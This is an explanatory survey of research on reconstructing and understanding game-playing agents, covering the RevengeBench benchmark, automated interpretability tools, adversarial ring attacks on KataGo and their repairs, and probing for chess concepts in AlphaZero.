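The hidden players, called targets, come from CodeClash, a competition in which language models write programs that play games against each other. Rahmani and colleagues collected about 15,000 of these programs. They discarded those that were broken, very simple or nearly identical to others, and kept 40 for each of five games. The 40 programs for each game then played a rated tournament, and the top 15 became targets, for a total of 75. Each target's opponents come from the other 39 programs for that game.

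In BattleSnake, each player steers a snake around a grid, looking for food and avoiding walls and snakes' bodies. A Halite player commands many cells of a map at once, and a RobotRumble player commands a team of robots that can move or attack. RoboCode players control a tank's speed, turning and firing, and poker players bet without seeing each other's cards. The target programs range from 29 to 443 lines of code.

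Because the targets are programs, the researchers can run a target and its reconstruction on the same state and compare the two actions, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation sounds right. The targets also never change, so the language model does not have to deal with a player that adapts to being studied.

### Five rounds of watching and experimenting

The language model starts with a simple working program for the game and has five rounds to turn it into a copy of the target. At the start of each round, the target plays 20 opponents, and the model receives a record of the states and the target's actions. It also receives a list of the states in which its current program would have acted differently. It then has 30 steps, each a single terminal command, to read the records, run its own analyses and edit its program.

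During a round, the model can also write up to five probe opponents, programs that play against the target to bring about chosen situations. To learn what a snake does when trapped against a wall, for example, the model has to write an opponent that can trap it there, because it cannot place the snake there directly. The model can use the record of that game, along with the others, to revise its program or design another probe opponent in the same round. Rahmani and colleagues also ran four of the models without probe opponents, to compare experiment with observation alone.

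### Scoring a reconstruction

The score is based on the action distance, which ranges from 0 for identical actions to 1 for completely different ones. Each game has its own definition. In BattleSnake, the distance is 0 if both programs choose the same direction and 1 if they do not, so the average distance is the share of moves that differ. The researchers decided against giving partial credit for a neighbouring direction, because a snake that turns the wrong way may die immediately.

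The other games allow partial credit. In Halite, the distance is the share of commanded cells for which the two programs give different commands. In RobotRumble, a robot that moves in the wrong direction counts as 0.5, and one that attacks when it should move counts as 1. RoboCode's measure averages the differences in five controls, each as a fraction of the control's range. In poker, folding is at distance 1 from any other action. For the remaining actions, the measure first calculates how much a player commits:

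c = log(1 + chips raised) / log(1 + chips in the player's stack)

The distance is the difference between the two values of c, where a check or call counts as a raise of 0. With a stack of 1,000 chips, a raise of 100 gives c = 0.668 and a raise of 90 gives 0.653, so the distance between them is about 0.015. If the reconstruction checks instead of raising 100, the distance is 0.668.

RevengeBench always compares the two programs in states that the target reached in its own games. If the reconstruction played its own games instead, it might score well by staying in situations where the right action is obvious.

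The recovery score shows how much of the starting program's distance the model removed:

recovery = 1 − D_min / D_0

D_0 is the average distance between the starting program and the target, and D_min is the lowest average distance the model achieved in any round. If the distance falls from 0.50 to 0.14, recovery is 1 − 0.14/0.50 = 0.72, or 72 per cent. This is the share of the starting distance that the model removed, not the share of actions that match. In BattleSnake, these distances would mean that the starting program agreed with the target on 50 moves in every 100 and the best reconstruction on 86.

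The score is also somewhat generous, because it uses the best of the five rounds rather than the last. Depending on the model, the final program was worse than an earlier version for 16 to 55 per cent of targets.

### From first guess to correction in BattleSnake

Rahmani and colleagues published GPT-5's reasoning during one round of BattleSnake. GPT-5 starts with the list of disagreements and reads the full boards where they occurred. It then writes a probe opponent that always takes the first safe move in a fixed order. Since this opponent does nothing at random, it is easier to see which patterns come from the target.

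GPT-5 sorts the target's moves by the position of the food to test the guess that the snake heads for food. It finds a state where this guess predicts left but the target went up. If the food is, for example, two squares left and three squares up, it is five steps away, and a move in either direction leaves four. "Go towards the food" therefore does not determine which move the snake makes. GPT-5's next guess is that the target has a rule for such ties, and it inspects a state where a vertical and a horizontal move both bring the snake closer to the food.

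GPT-5's revised hypothesis is that the target discards unsafe moves, chooses a move that brings it closer to the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves to break ties. GPT-5 writes these rules into its program and plans a small test of their predictions against the next round's games.

A revision can also make the program worse, and the new games in each round made such mistakes visible. In round 4 of a BattleSnake run, GPT-5 attributed a sharp drop in agreement to its own last change, which had made the snake chase food only vertically and otherwise try down, up, right and left in that order. Similarly, on one target, GPT-5.4-mini started with a good hypothesis, made an edit that increased the distance, and corrected it by the fifth round.

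### How much the models recovered

Across twelve language models, average recovery ranged from 34 per cent for GPT-oss-120b to 72 per cent for GPT-5. Complete recovery was rare. GPT-5.5 with low reasoning effort achieved it most often, removing at least 99 per cent of the distance for only 7 of the 75 targets.

Models can learn more from the records than these figures show. All twelve models used the same minimal software, which gave them little more than a terminal. With OpenAI's Codex software and high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 reached 83 per cent, and its average distance fell from 0.15 to 0.08.

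The starting program is a weak baseline. For a stricter one, Rahmani and colleagues randomly drew five other competent programs for the same game as each target and kept the one closest to it. The table compares that baseline with two of the models. Its last column shows how consistent the recovery scores were when Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, attempted every target five times. A value near 1 means that scores varied much more between targets than between repeated runs.

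| Game | Median length of targets, in lines | Distance: closest of five other programs | Distance: GPT-5 | Distance: GPT-5.4-mini | Consistency across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 234 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Halite | 86 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Poker | 227 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| RoboCode | 125 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| RobotRumble | 74 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

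In most games, the reconstructions are clearly closer to the target than other programs are, so they contain something specific to that player. In RoboCode, however, GPT-5 only slightly improved on the baseline, and GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B did worse than the baseline, with distances of 0.16 to 0.19. Gemma's recovery score was still about 34 per cent, so a reconstruction can have a positive recovery score but resemble the target less than some unrelated program does.

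Longer programs were not consistently harder to recover. The poker targets are among the longest, yet the models matched them most closely. A target's strength also barely predicted how hard it was to recover, with a rank correlation of 0.10, where 0 means no relation. This is poor evidence that strong players are no harder to explain than weak ones, because all the targets came from the top of their tournaments and had similar ratings. In BattleSnake the ratings ran from 1509 to 1599, so the strongest target would be expected to score only about 63 per cent against the weakest.

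In Halite, RobotRumble and, to a lesser degree, RoboCode, a target that was hard in one run was often easy in the next, and which targets were hard also depended on the model. No property of the targets could therefore predict their difficulty well. Because of this variation, Rahmani and colleagues recommend several runs for fine comparisons between models in these three games.

### What experiments added to observation

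With probe opponents, the average distance was lower in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game tested. The average improvement was only 0.013, which in BattleSnake would mean about one more matching move in every 77. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, by 0.052 on average, and GPT-5 improved by 0.013. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B improved by almost nothing overall. In BattleSnake, GPT-5.4-mini did much worse with probe opponents, with an average distance of 0.32 compared with 0.21 without them.

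Chance could account for some of the individual gains. Gemma's distance for the same Halite target typically varied by about 0.2 between runs. Averaging over 15 targets reduces this to about 0.05, and the difference between two such averages has a typical error of about 0.075. If DeepSeek v4 Pro's results vary as much, its largest gain, 0.087 in Halite, is not much bigger than that error. The general direction across games is better evidence than any single gain.

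Some models designed better experiments than others. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided occupied squares and walls, reasoning that longer games would put the target in more varied situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted an opponent that did nothing, which shows how the target behaves when left alone but cannot force it into a difficult choice.

Some models also wrote probe opponents that crashed, which used up their allowance without giving them any information. Others ran out of steps. Those that used the most steps reached the limit of 30 in about 70 per cent of rounds, sometimes because they kept running an analysis script with the same error. Experiments use steps that a model could use to analyse the records it already has, so a model that experiments poorly may do better by only studying those records.

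The benchmark's design also leaves little room for experiments to help. Over five rounds, a model is given 100 ordinary games and can add at most 25 of its own. The score measures only how well the reconstruction matches the target in games against ordinary opponents, so discovering what the target does in situations those opponents never create doesn't raise the score. The small gain therefore shows that experiments added little to predicting ordinary play, but not that they add little to understanding the target.

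Revision seems to have mattered more. In one comparison, GPT-5 wrote five separate programs from a single round of records, and a formula chose the one that fitted best. The average distance was 0.23. When GPT-5 instead revised one program over five rounds without experiments, the average distance was 0.16, although it also had more games to learn from. GPT-5's recovery rose from 67 to 72 per cent when it kept the full history of its work from round to round.

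Rahmani and colleagues also replaced the records with written summaries of the target's apparent rules. GPT-5.4-mini's average distance rose from 0.23 to 0.35, which suggests the summaries lost details the model needed. But in Halite, GPT-5 did much better with summaries than with the records, at 0.20 compared with 0.37. A Halite record contains commands for many cells in every state, so a summary may make the overall pattern easier to see.

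### Using a reconstruction to win

A reconstruction could also be useful without being exact. To test this, Rahmani and colleagues had language models write programs to beat a target and revise them over five rounds of 30 games. Some challengers saw only the rules of the game, some also saw the reconstruction, and some saw the target's real source code. The contests covered every game except poker and, in each game, used the five targets whose reconstructions were most accurate.

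All five challenger models had a higher average win rate with the reconstruction than with the rules alone, and the highest with the real code. For GPT-5, the benefit of having information about the opponent shrank over the rounds because it learned to beat the targets from the results of its own games. Weaker models kept more of the benefit because their programs hardly improved without that information.

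Rahmani and colleagues found that challengers with lower win rates without a reconstruction gained more from having one. Part of this relationship is arithmetic. The gain is the win rate with the reconstruction minus the win rate without it, so a challenger that by chance does badly without it appears to gain more.

The contests also lack a comparison group that saw a different strong program for the same game. Challengers who saw only the rules had no competent program to learn from, so the others may have benefited partly from seeing a working example of how to play. The missing group would have shown how much of the gain came from knowing this particular opponent.

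### Accurate on average and wrong where it matters

Even a very accurate reconstruction may fail in the few situations that decide games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows this for a related task, in which a language model writes a game's rules as code and a search program uses that code to plan its moves. Developers typically accept such code if it correctly predicts every change of state in a sample of randomly played games.

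The experiment used a small form of chess on a five-by-five board, with an extra rule that the player with more material wins if the game reaches 100 moves. Random games rarely last that long, so the rule decides only about 2.5 per cent of them, but it decides about half of the games between competent programs. Code that left out the rule could pass the check on random games, and it was correct for at least 98 per cent of the states the search visited. Yet a player using rules without it scored only 0.404 points per game against one with the full rules, counting a draw as half a point, compared with 0.495 when both players had the full rules. Each score comes from 2,400 games.

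The probability that a sample of random games misses a rule is

(1 − r)^N

where r is the share of random games that the rule decides and N is the number of games in the sample. With r = 0.0253 and 40 games, the probability is 36 per cent. Aguilar Martín asked a language model 20 times to write the code from a description that omitted the extra rule. Nine versions passed the check, all of them from samples in which the rule never came into play. They cost their players 0.154 points per game, more than the missing rule alone had cost.

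A sample of 200 games would miss this rule less than 1 per cent of the time. But if a rule decides only one random game in 10,000, the sample would miss it about 98 per cent of the time, and strong players might trigger it regularly. Changing the kind of game in the sample can be more effective. In Beacon, a game with hidden information that Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a faulty program passed 8,156 checks without an error and then lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a competent player exposed four errors.

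Random samples can mislead, but in several small games with complete rules, code that passed the check was also accurate in strong play. For tic-tac-toe, Aguilar Martín confirmed this by checking all 5,478 reachable states.

RevengeBench is less vulnerable to this problem because its targets play against real programs, not random ones. But those opponents all come from one pool, and a stronger player might take the target into situations where the reconstruction is wrong. The action distance also gives every state equal weight. If a reconstruction differs from a snake program on one move in 100, its distance is only 0.01, but that one move could steer the snake into a wall.

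### From short programs to trained networks

Two programs can also choose the same actions for different reasons. Suppose one snake program has a rule to prefer vertical moves in a tie. Another has no such rule, but it checks up, down, left and right in that order and keeps the first of the equally good moves. Both programs make the same move in every state, so their action distance is zero and no probe opponent could reveal a difference. "It prefers vertical moves" describes how the first program works, but in the second the preference is a side effect of the order in which it checks moves, and changing that order would change how it plays.

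Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that many programs may fit a limited number of games, and that a reconstruction may be only one of them. They had the source code of every target, but their score compares only actions, so it measures how well a model can predict and imitate a player, not whether the model has found the mechanism.

The targets are also much easier to reconstruct than a trained agent would be. They are short, do not adapt to their opponents over repeated games, and do not disguise their strategy. They were also written by language models, so when GPT-5 guesses that a snake program first removes unsafe moves and then heads for food, it may be drawing on how a language model would normally write such a program. A network like KataGo's learned its weights from millions of games, and there may be no readable program of a few hundred lines that makes the same choices.

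Research on recovering readable strategies in chess is at an earlier stage. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) used 1,297 moves by beginners to learn tactics as logical rules. A rule can express a fork, for example, in which a piece moves to a square where it attacks two others. The rules imitated beginners better than random moves did, which is a far lower standard than matching a strong player.

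### Other automated investigators

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, which lets a language model investigate an agent by changing a situation directly instead of having to bring it about through play. When a user asks why an agent did something, the model can query a simulator up to ten times before it answers. It can remove an agent, add one, make one act differently, or check what one was doing at a given time. In one driving scenario, a car changes lanes to the left. When AXIS removes another car that had cut in front of it, the first car stays in its lane, so AXIS names the second car as the cause. Over ten driving scenarios, the perceived correctness of explanations, as judged by another language model, was at least 7.7 per cent higher for each of five language models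 than for the same models without a simulator. The reported scores are for the best-rated explanation from all rounds of questioning, which favours AXIS over a baseline that had only one attempt. AXIS did poorly when drivers behaved irrationally or when important vehicles were hidden from view.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes HYVE, which, unlike RevengeBench and AXIS, examines the inside of a network. It was tested mainly on small transformers whose inner workings the researchers already knew. HYVE receives a list of the components that perform a task and takes them one at a time. It records a component's activations, proposes what the component does, and tests the proposal with ablation or activation patching. If the test contradicts the proposal, HYVE makes a new one. On 84 networks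 with 163 labelled components, the best language model put 79 per cent of components in the right one of five categories, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common category. Written descriptions of the components were less accurate, and the best model scored 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but failed more often in testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. In a case study on how Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, adds three numbers, HYVE explained 8 of 10 components correctly. In all these cases, researchers had already found the relevant components, which would be a large task in itself for a strong game-playing network.

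*ATLAS*, by Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), relies on observation alone. A language model sorts the steps in an agent's recorded runs into a small set of categories, and an algorithm turns the sorted runs into a diagram of states with the probability of moving from each state to the next. The researchers tested the diagrams partly by using them to produce hints for a weaker model. In their case study on security testing, the best of four kinds of hint raised that model's success rate from 5.0 to 28.3 per cent. This improvement does not show that the diagram captures the first agent's reasons.

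*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to reconstructing a trained agent, because its subjects include language models as well as people. The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model modify programs and keeps those that score well. Programs scored well if they were simple and accurately predicted a player's next move in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people, who made 129,087 choices against 15 computer opponents, and from four language models, which made 90,000 choices each. The resulting programs predicted behaviour better than an established type of behavioural game theory model, and at least as well as a neural network.

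The program for people keeps one count of how often the opponent has played each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash keep a separate count for each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 uses an even larger table. Suppose an opponent always follows rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. A single count shows only that it plays each move a third of the time, but a program with a larger table can predict the next move. This could explain why these three models won more often than people did.

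Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, which is appropriate because many programs of different complexity predicted the choices almost equally well. The researchers selected the simplest program whose score was within 0.005 of the best. The program for people also describes an average over 411 players, some of whom may have tracked their opponents more closely than it suggests. The researchers propose looking for signs of the programs' calculations in the language models' activations, which would test the mechanism as well as the predictions.

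## KataGo: a weakness that its record of wins did not show

A habit that ordinary opponents never trigger would not affect a RevengeBench score, but the Go program KataGo has lost games because of one. KataGo plays far better than the best professionals, many of whom study with it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games but loses to amateurs.

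### Groups, liberties and rings

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even by moving first, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, and the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it. Players often leave dead stones on the board because capturing them would waste moves.

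Much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive. Most groups branch like a tree, but occasionally one joins up with itself to form a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The same rules apply to a ring as to any other group, and someone who has played for a few months can often see when one is in danger.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker, starting from random weights, to beat KataGo. The attacker learned by playing against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed, instead of against itself. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights directly. When the attacker searched, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker first played early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it was winning often enough, it moved on to a stronger version, and later to KataGo with more search.

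The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass when the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After KataGo's last move in these games, its value estimate put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent, but KataGo won only 1.2 per cent of them. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost every game.

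They repeated the training against KataGo with this rule, and the second attacker found the ring attack. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the extra rule. Visits are the simulated lines of play that KataGo searches before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
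| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than any human. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Fifty games are too few to establish a difference between the last two rows, but search clearly helps KataGo somewhat.

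### How the attack works

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, analysed a typical game in which KataGo had 1,600 visits per move. The attacker played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began building a small group that any strong player would consider dead. KataGo surrounded it and took control of the centre. From move 74, the attacker slowly enclosed KataGo's surrounding stones, which had joined into a ring. Until the attacker's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with an easy move, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

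In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the end and then drops sharply, often one move before the capture.

KataGo's search can miss a capture only a few moves away because the network's policy and value estimates direct it. If those estimates treat the ring as safe, moves that would rescue it appear to gain nothing. Pelrine picked ten positions, from games against an earlier version of the attacker, in which KataGo had its last chance to win. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight. After the attacker trained against deeper searches, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's decisive mistake and the capture, up from 6.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

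### People learn the attack

Pelrine studied the attacker's games and used its method without a computer's help. On an online Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available there, a customised KataGo, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

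This is a teaching test with an unusually clear result. Pelrine learned a short description of a fault and used it to predict what KataGo would fail to do. Ordinary skill at Go cannot account for the wins, because even top professionals normally lose to these programs. The description also worked against programs other than KataGo, but the trained attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, perhaps because it chose its moves as if they would reply like KataGo.

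### An explanation that fitted almost every game

KataGo repeatedly failed to save valuable rings of stones from the attacker when it easily could have. These failures contradict the explanation that KataGo understands which groups are alive. Before the attack, that would have seemed a safe explanation of part of its strength, because it fits nearly everything KataGo does in ordinary games, where it defends groups in danger and abandons dead ones.

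The accuracy of an explanation is an average over the positions used to test it. If a share f of those positions contain a ring in danger, the accuracy is

(1 − f) × a + f × b

where a is the accuracy on other positions and b the accuracy on rings. Suppose that a is 99 per cent and b is 10 per cent. If one position in 1,000 contains such a ring, overall accuracy is 98.9 per cent, and if half of them do, it is 54.5 per cent. Ordinary games resemble the first case, and the attacker brings about something closer to the second.

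Searching for failures therefore tests the explanation. The attacker is rewarded for winning, and a weak player can beat KataGo only where KataGo's judgement is badly wrong, so training leads the attacker to such positions. Nobody has to guess beforehand what they look like. Wang and colleagues discovered the weakness with rings only after training the attacker. Filan's example of a new strategy, copying the opponent's moves, would not have exposed this weakness, because a simple version of that strategy rarely beats KataGo when KataGo uses search.

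Failing to find a successful attack is much weaker evidence than finding one. Wang and colleagues also wrote some simple attacks by hand, such as playing around the edge of the board, and none worked well against KataGo with the passing rule. After 220 million training steps, even the trained attacker won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final version was trained for 545 million steps. Someone who had stopped at 220 million could have concluded that search made KataGo safe.

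An agent can also avoid a failure without detecting the danger. As it developed, the attacker began to lose more often to one early, weak version of KataGo. From the games, Wang and colleagues suspected that this version was no better than later ones at detecting the traps. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group under attack.

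### Two boards that differ by one stone

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical boards. One board in each pair had a closed ring. On the other, they left a gap in the ring by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving a stone by one space. The same groups remained alive or dead, the best moves stayed the same, and the score changed by a point at most. But in the two pairs where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the closed ring itself triggers the error, because if large groups or complicated fights were the problem, both boards should have caused it.

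They then ran the network on the two boards without search and compared its activations. Each layer they examined has several channels, each with one activation for every point on the board. At layer 26 of about 40, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, and no earlier layer had a comparable difference. In a fourth pair, where the ring was broken on both boards, changing a stone had no unusual effect on these channels, so they were not reacting to just any small change.

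On the same board, the channels also differed between the original network and a later version trained on ring positions. This is a second link between the channels and the weakness.

But the analysis did not establish the cause. The original and retrained networks began to diverge clearly around layer 21, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root of the problem. Those channels could, for example, encode the network's estimate of who is winning, which would differ between any two boards that the network evaluates differently, whatever the reason.

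Activation patching could help decide this. A researcher would copy these channels' activations from the board with the broken ring into a run on the board with the closed ring, and check whether the evaluation changed to match. Copying other channels should have less effect. Wang and colleagues compared activations without changing them, and recommended studying these channels further and perhaps trying targeted interventions on them.

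David Wu, KataGo's developer, has proposed an explanation for why KataGo rates the ring as so safe. As information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network's layers, it may travel all the way round the ring, so that the network counts the same liberties again and overestimates how many the ring has.

*David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, a Go Magic interview published in March 2026, gives another possible explanation. An eye normally fails to protect a group if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A ring can survive with two such eyes, so a network that relies on the usual pattern will misjudge it. But this error alone would make a network underrate the ring's safety, whereas KataGo overrates it in the attack. Wu acknowledges that people aren't entirely sure why networks make these mistakes.

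### Repairs and new attacks

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions. He had spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. By May 2023, the new version of KataGo, when using search, lost none of 400 games to the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

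Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they trained KataGo and the attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker, which then trained against the improved KataGo. For the other, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network.

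| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
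| Transformer program | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though the network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids.

The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat almost every earlier attacker nearly all the time with a moderate amount of search. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits. However, training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended network, and a human expert could carry out several of the new attacks by hand.

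The new ring attacks differ in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but they were enough to defeat networks trained on other rings. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs learn easily. Their evidence comes from how the networks play. A network might represent rings but not use that information to judge whether they are safe, so testing the conclusion also requires examining the networks' activations.

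### Does a failed repair mean that the cause is unknown?

Researchers found the weaknesses that remained in a retrained KataGo by training new attackers, rather than by predicting which rings it would still misjudge. This suggests that they could recognise the fault without knowing its cause in any detail. If they had known exactly why KataGo misjudges rings, they should have been able to make that prediction.

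One proposed cause, KataGo's convolutional network, did lead to a clear prediction. Most layers in such a network combine information only from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that it learns a local way of judging whether groups are alive, which fails on larger groups. If convolution was to blame, the transformer program should have been safe, because any part of the board can influence any other within a single layer of a transformer. But it lost 78 per cent of its games to an attacker trained against it and, at 512 visits, 2.5 per cent to the original attacker, which had never played it before.

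This result shows that the weakness does not depend on convolution. A local method of judging groups could still be the cause, because a transformer could learn one too. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses the ring attack to test how well a network with both convolutional and transformer layers handles information from the whole board.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, since an agent that plays only against itself may rarely explore positions that both sides misjudge. They reached this view by elimination, and they allow that the problem may lie in deep learning more generally. Training a strong Go program without self-play and attacking it in the same way would be a more direct test.

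People may understand a fault well and still have no easy way to fix it. Go programs have long had trouble with ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board. Each side has only one reasonable move at a time, and the outcome depends on stones that may be far away. The problem is easy to understand, but Wu's solution still required a separate program that reads ladders and gives its results to the network. Rings may be too varied for a similar solution. In the *Go Magic* interview, Wu points out that a fight between groups can involve different numbers of liberties, eyes of different sizes and three or four groups at once, so there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

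Repairs can also succeed without an explanation of the weakness. The passing rule stopped the first attack completely, but it did not show why KataGo had estimated its chance of winning to be so high.

The reply correctly argues that a failed repair does not prove ignorance, but this defends only the description of the fault, which already had good support from the games people won by exploiting it. The proposed causes need separate evidence, and the clearest test so far, of whether convolution is a cause, had a negative result.

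### KataGo in 2026

Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start. The Go teacher Nate Morse told the game designer Frank Lantz that the ring attack played no part in these wins and that its obvious forms no longer work. Morse expects KataGo to have many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand.

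In July 2026, the KataGo project released its first version that supports transformers, a new type of network for KataGo, and in late August it began using them for self-play. Its highest-rated network is now a transformer. The ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they could easily fail to reveal a weakness that those networks share.

Tseng and colleagues' attack on a transformer is only partial evidence about the new ones, because that transformer had trained entirely on its own games, without KataGo's collection of ring positions. Training a fresh attacker against the new networks would directly test whether they are safer.

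## AlphaZero: chess concepts found in the network and taught to grandmasters

KataGo misjudges rings of stones that amateurs soon learn to judge, so a network can play better than any human without sharing all the ideas that people use. Chess is good for finding out which ideas a network shares, because players have named many of theirs and programmers have written formulas for them. Material, for example, is the total value of a side's pieces, and king safety measures how well protected its king is from attack. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used such formulas to look for human concepts inside DeepMind's chess program. A later team with several of the same members looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people do not have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

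AlphaZero learned chess entirely through self-play, without seeing any human games, so any human concept in its network must have developed through its own play. A network trained on human games, by contrast, might represent king safety only because it imitates people who care about it.

### Reading human concepts from the network

The main part of AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 for each square of the board. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complicated one, mobility, scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Many of the concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a strong chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116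 themselves.

For each concept, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. The training penalised large weights, which pushed the probe to rely on a small share of the activations. They scored the probe on new positions with

r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe did no better than guessing the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is accuracy rescaled so that 50 per cent counts as 0.

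They repeated this for every block and for many copies of the network saved during a million-step training run. The scores for each concept form a grid that shows where in the network a probe can read the concept and when in training it became readable. The grid includes two baselines, which are probes trained on the raw input and probes trained on the untrained network.

For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly from block to block and usually levelled off by the tenth. Probes could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75. They could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, more accurately in later blocks. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), a longer, earlier version of the paper, concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without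 help from search. A second training run gave similar results.

Probes failed on some concepts, many of them about pawns. Other concepts, such as Stockfish's measure of threats, were easiest to read in an early block and much harder to read in later ones. Perhaps the network uses the information about threats for an intermediate calculation and then discards it or stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later blocks, even though AlphaZero was still improving. A network therefore does not always resemble a human formula more closely as it gets stronger.

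Some of the probes' errors had a clear cause. In 12 extreme cases, the probe's prediction of Stockfish's overall score was much too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search continues until the exchange of pieces is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

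### The order in which AlphaZero learned

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate directly from a weighted sum of the concepts, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. When they used only piece counts, the weights settled after about 128,000 training steps close to the piece values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a knight. When they used a wider set of concepts, material began to predict the value estimate at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility became useful from about 32,000.

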